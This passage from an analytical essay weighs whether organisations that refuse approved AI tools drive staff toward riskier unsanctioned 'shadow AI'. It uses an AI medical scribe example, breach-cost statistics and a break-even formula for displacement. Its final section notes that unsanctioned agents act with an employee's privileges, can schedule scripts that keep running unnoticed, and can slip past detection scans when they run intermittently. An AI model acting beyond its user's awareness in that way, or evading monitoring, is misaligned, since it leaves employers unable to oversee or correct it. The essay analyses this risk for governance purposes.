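Suppose again that an AI scribe leaves a penicillin allergy out of a note. If the hospital supplied the scribe, it may be able to retrieve the draft and the doctor's changes to work out what went wrong. If the doctor used a personal account, only the doctor can log in, and the hospital may not know that AI wrote the note. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) points out that an organisation can't preserve evidence for a lawsuit in a system it doesn't know exists.

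The hospital also loses control over patients' data. Its contract with an approved supplier can forbid training on the recordings and require their deletion, whereas a personal account is subject to whatever terms the doctor accepted. Software on work computers can restore some control. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) describes tools that detect staff pasting client records into a chatbot and block the transfer. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that 67% of people who used AI on company devices did so through non-corporate accounts, so such tools could catch some unsanctioned use, though not what a doctor does on a private phone.

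Checks on the output change less, because the doctor should read the note before signing it whichever tool produced it. But the hospital hasn't tested the phone app and can't review a sample of its notes.

The ability to learn from errors may suffer most. If an AI scribe omits an allergy from one in 1,000 notes, a hospital that uses it for 1,000 consultations a week would see about one such error a week and could spot the pattern. Ten doctors who each use a private app for 20 consultations a week would each see such an error about once a year, if they noticed it at all, and might dismiss it as a fluke.

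*From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 32 leaders at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations. All but one organisation reported widespread unsanctioned AI use, in some cases by administrators with extensive access to computer systems. The researchers found no major incidents, but this is only mildly reassuring because leaders who can't see the use may also miss its consequences. The researchers' main concern is that companies lose the records they need to show regulators what happened and who was responsible.

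### Approval without supervision

Employers often supervise approved tools badly too. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* covers 600 organisations that had suffered a breach. Only 37% had policies to manage AI or detect unsanctioned use, and 34% of those with policies regularly audited for unsanctioned AI, or about one in eight of all the organisations.

Only 40% of breached organisations used access controls on their AI models and data, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). Among those that had suffered a breach of their own AI, 92% lacked proper controls. This suggests that weak controls make such breaches more likely, though badly run organisations may have other weaknesses that explain the difference.

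The critics' argument is weaker if approved tools are poorly supervised, because staff then lose less oversight when a refusal pushes them to other tools. If nobody reads the approved scribe's logs, the logs may help a patient's lawyer after an injury, but they don't prevent the injury. Doctors might even check an approved scribe's notes less carefully than a phone app's because they assume somebody else has tested the scribe.

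### The break-even rule

As explained earlier, a restriction raises the total harm from AI only when the displaced use does more harm than the blocked use would have done:

*d* × *u* > *s*

Here *d* is the displacement share, *u* is the average harm from an unsanctioned use, and *s* is the average harm from a sanctioned use. The restriction therefore leaves total harm unchanged when *d* equals *s* / *u*.

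| Harm from an unsanctioned use, compared with a sanctioned one | Displacement share above which a restriction raises total harm |
|---|---|
| The same | Never |
| 1.5 times | 67% |
| 2 times | 50% |
| 3 times | 33% |
| 5 times | 20% |
| 10 times | 10% |

If unsanctioned use is three times as harmful as sanctioned use, for example, the restriction does more harm than good only if more than a third of the blocked use reappears. The 15% to 50% range for office workers spans that threshold.

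The rule doesn't count the benefits lost when AI use stops instead of moving to another tool. Suppose the hospital's scribe would handle 50,000 consultations a year, saving £6 of doctors' time and doing £2 of harm in each. A phone app saves the same time but does £6 of harm per consultation. If the hospital refuses the scribe and doctors use the app in 20% of those consultations, harm to patients falls from £100,000 to £60,000. But doctors lose £240,000 of time savings in the other 40,000 consultations, so the refusal causes a net loss of £200,000.

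If *b* is the benefit of each use, sanctioned or not, a refusal makes society worse off when

*d* × *u* + (1 − *d*) × *b* > *s*

The left-hand side is a weighted average of *u* and *b*. If both are greater than *s*, their average is too, whatever the displacement share. Refusing a tool whose benefits exceed its harm is therefore wasteful even if no doctor uses a phone app instead. Critics need step 4 only for their stronger claim that the refusal also makes people less safe.

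Some staff also use unsanctioned AI even when they have an approved tool, as the Community Bank employee did. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues heard that unsanctioned use persisted after organisations introduced official tools. A ban doesn't cause this use, so the use shouldn't count as displacement, though a ban might make it more dangerous.

Suppose staff use AI 1,000 times a week, with 800 sanctioned uses and 200 unsanctioned. Each sanctioned use does one unit of harm and each unsanctioned use does three, for a total of 1,400. If a ban moves 20% of the sanctioned use to unsanctioned tools and ends the rest, there are 360 unsanctioned uses, and harm falls to 1,080. But if secrecy also stops staff from asking colleagues to check their work, and each unsanctioned use then does four units of harm, the total rises to 1,440. Displacement is 20% in both cases, so measuring it alone would not show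 whether the ban reduced harm.

In Bello and Hastings's model, a ban leaves the risk close to its original level, a result that follows from their assumptions. The model calculates risk from how many of seven kinds of technical control an employer uses, and it assumes that an employer relying on a ban uses none of them. Staff behaviour doesn't enter the calculation, so a ban gets the same score whether everyone obeys it or no one does. The model supports adding technical controls to a ban, but it isn't evidence that bans fail.

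### What breaches cost

The best-known figure on the harm from unsanctioned AI is IBM's 2025 finding that it added $670,000 to the average cost of a breach. Breaches cost an average of $4.74 million at organisations with a lot of unsanctioned AI and $4.07 million at those with little or none.

But that figure compares organisations, which may differ in many other ways. A company that doesn't know which AI tools its staff use may also be slow to install security updates. Comparing with incidents involving the organisations' own AI is closer to what the break-even rule requires, and that gap is much smaller. The 2026 costs in the table come from Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) for unsanctioned AI, and for the organisations' own AI from *AI Governance Gaps Drive Record Breach Costs* (2026) by Kiteworks, which sells data security products.

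| Comparison | With unsanctioned AI | Comparison group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025: a lot of unsanctioned AI, compared with little or none | $4.74 million | $4.07 million | 16% |
| 2025: incidents with unsanctioned AI, compared with the organisation's own AI | $4.63 million | $4.46 million | 4% |
| 2026: the same comparison | $5.39 million | $5.33 million | 1% |

Small differences like these could easily be due to chance. IBM warns that margins of error can't be calculated from its sample, and the costs are estimates from interviews, not accounting records.

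Incidents with unsanctioned AI seem to be common. Baker Donelson reports that the share of studied organisations that had one rose from 20% in 2025 to 43% in 2026. The 2025 figure covers any security incident involving unsanctioned AI, whether or not it exposed data, so the rise to 43% doesn't mean that unsanctioned AI caused 43% of breaches. In 2026, 49% of such incidents led to data loss or compromise, according to Emerging Europe.

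Verizon's data suggest that careless staff cause only a small share of confirmed breaches, meaning those in which someone unauthorised definitely obtained data. Verizon (2026) attributes just under 4% of more than 22,000 breaches to insiders misusing their access, a category that includes AI data leaks. Convenience was the motive in about 60% of these cases, or roughly 2% of all breaches. Many of those had nothing to do with AI, such as an employee emailing company data to a personal account to work from home. Another 9% or so of breaches came from mistakes such as sending data to the wrong person. Uploads that nobody notices go unreported, so the true share is probably higher.

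Verizon also analysed 858,440 events in which security software caught staff sending data to AI tools that their employer didn't trust. Source code was the most common type of data. These events show what staff try to share, but few may have led to a breach.

Another Verizon figure, 45%, is easy to misread. The report's summary describes it as regular users of AI on company devices, "authorized or not", but Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), presents it as employees' use of unapproved AI.

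### Why cost per breach isn't harm per use

Two tools can have equally expensive breaches but very different risks per use. If an approved chatbot has one $5 million breach in a million uses, the average breach cost is $5 per use. If unsanctioned chatbots have one such breach in 200,000 uses, the average is $25. The break-even rule depends on this cost per use, but the breach studies don't report how often staff used each kind of tool.

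IBM's 2026 figures allow only a rough illustration. Incidents with unsanctioned AI affected 43% of organisations and breaches of their own AI affected 21%, at about the same average cost. The implied harm per use depends on how much staff used each:

| Amount of unsanctioned use, compared with sanctioned use | Implied harm per unsanctioned use | Displacement share at which a ban breaks even |
|---|---|---|
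| Half as much | About 4 times a sanctioned use | 24% |
| The same | About 2 times | 48% |
| Twice as much | About the same | 97% |

None of these rows is a good estimate. The 43% and 21% count organisations with at least one incident, not the number of incidents, and the 21% includes attacks on AI systems that staff may never use. Staff may also have hidden some incidents involving unsanctioned AI. But the table shows that the same breach data can support or undermine the critics' argument, depending on an assumption about use that nobody has checked.

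Breach costs also leave out most of the harm to patients and clients. IBM counts what the organisation spends on investigation, notification and response, including legal costs and fines, plus the business it loses. A customer's months of anxiety over stolen details count only if the organisation pays for them. The 2025 study covered breaches of 2,960 to 113,620 records, so an incident like the Ontario hospital's, in which an AI notetaker recorded a discussion of seven patients, would be far too small to include.

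These figures cover only data leaks, so they omit harms such as a patient receiving penicillin because of a faulty note, bad legal advice, and unfair rejections of job applicants. Researchers also pay less attention to such errors than to data exposure. Of 24 studies that Bello and Hastings reviewed, 14 examined data exposure in depth and nine examined false or unreliable output.

This gap matters because using a personal account probably increases the risk of a leak more than the risk of a wrong answer. Suppose the £2 of harm from each sanctioned use of the scribe consists of £1.80 from clinical errors and 20p from data leaks. If a phone app makes the errors one and a half times as harmful and the leaks ten times as harmful, the total rises to £4.70, which is 2.35 times as much. A ban would then raise total harm only if staff moved more than about 43% of the blocked use to the app. At a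 bank, where leaks might account for most of the harm, a much lower share would be enough.

Unsanctioned AI is involved in many security incidents, and these cost organisations about as much as incidents involving their own AI. It's plausible that each unsanctioned use is also riskier, especially for confidential data. But the evidence doesn't show that it is two to seven times as harmful, so step 4 remains unproven. Researchers could test it in a hospital by comparing error rates in notes from approved and unapproved AI scribes, and how many patients were harmed as a result.

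### When the unsanctioned tool can act

AI agents could make unsanctioned use much more harmful, because they can alter data and systems as well as leak data. Canale and Soulis explain that an agent on an employee's computer acts with that employee's privileges. If the employee can delete customer records or change a payment system, so can the agent. It can also schedule a script that keeps running after the employee has forgotten about it.

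Employers can detect some of these agents. Canale and Soulis tested their own detection software on 12 artificial agents, running each test five times on one computer. The software found every agent in most runs, but it detected an agent that worked intermittently in only about one scan in three, and it could miss agents that ran very briefly. An employer that banned agents and relied on such scans could miss some of them.

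Approved agents are dangerous too, and may have access to more systems than an employee's own agent. Baker Donelson reports that only 46% of organisations in IBM's 2026 study secured the accounts and credentials that software uses in AI workflows. If an approved agent can reach the whole customer database and an employee's own agent can reach only a few files, the approved one could do more harm. The break-even rule would then favour refusing it, even if many staff used their own agents instead.

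There is little evidence yet of how often unsanctioned agents cause harm at work. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor's data on nearly 10,000 software developers' setups, about half of which had at least one connector that lets an agent use other software. Some of these connectors were missing from the company's central inventory. But Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, whose interviews ended in April 2026, found no evidence of unsanctioned agents at the Australian infrastructure organisations. The unsanctioned use that leaders there described was mostly people typing into public chatbots.
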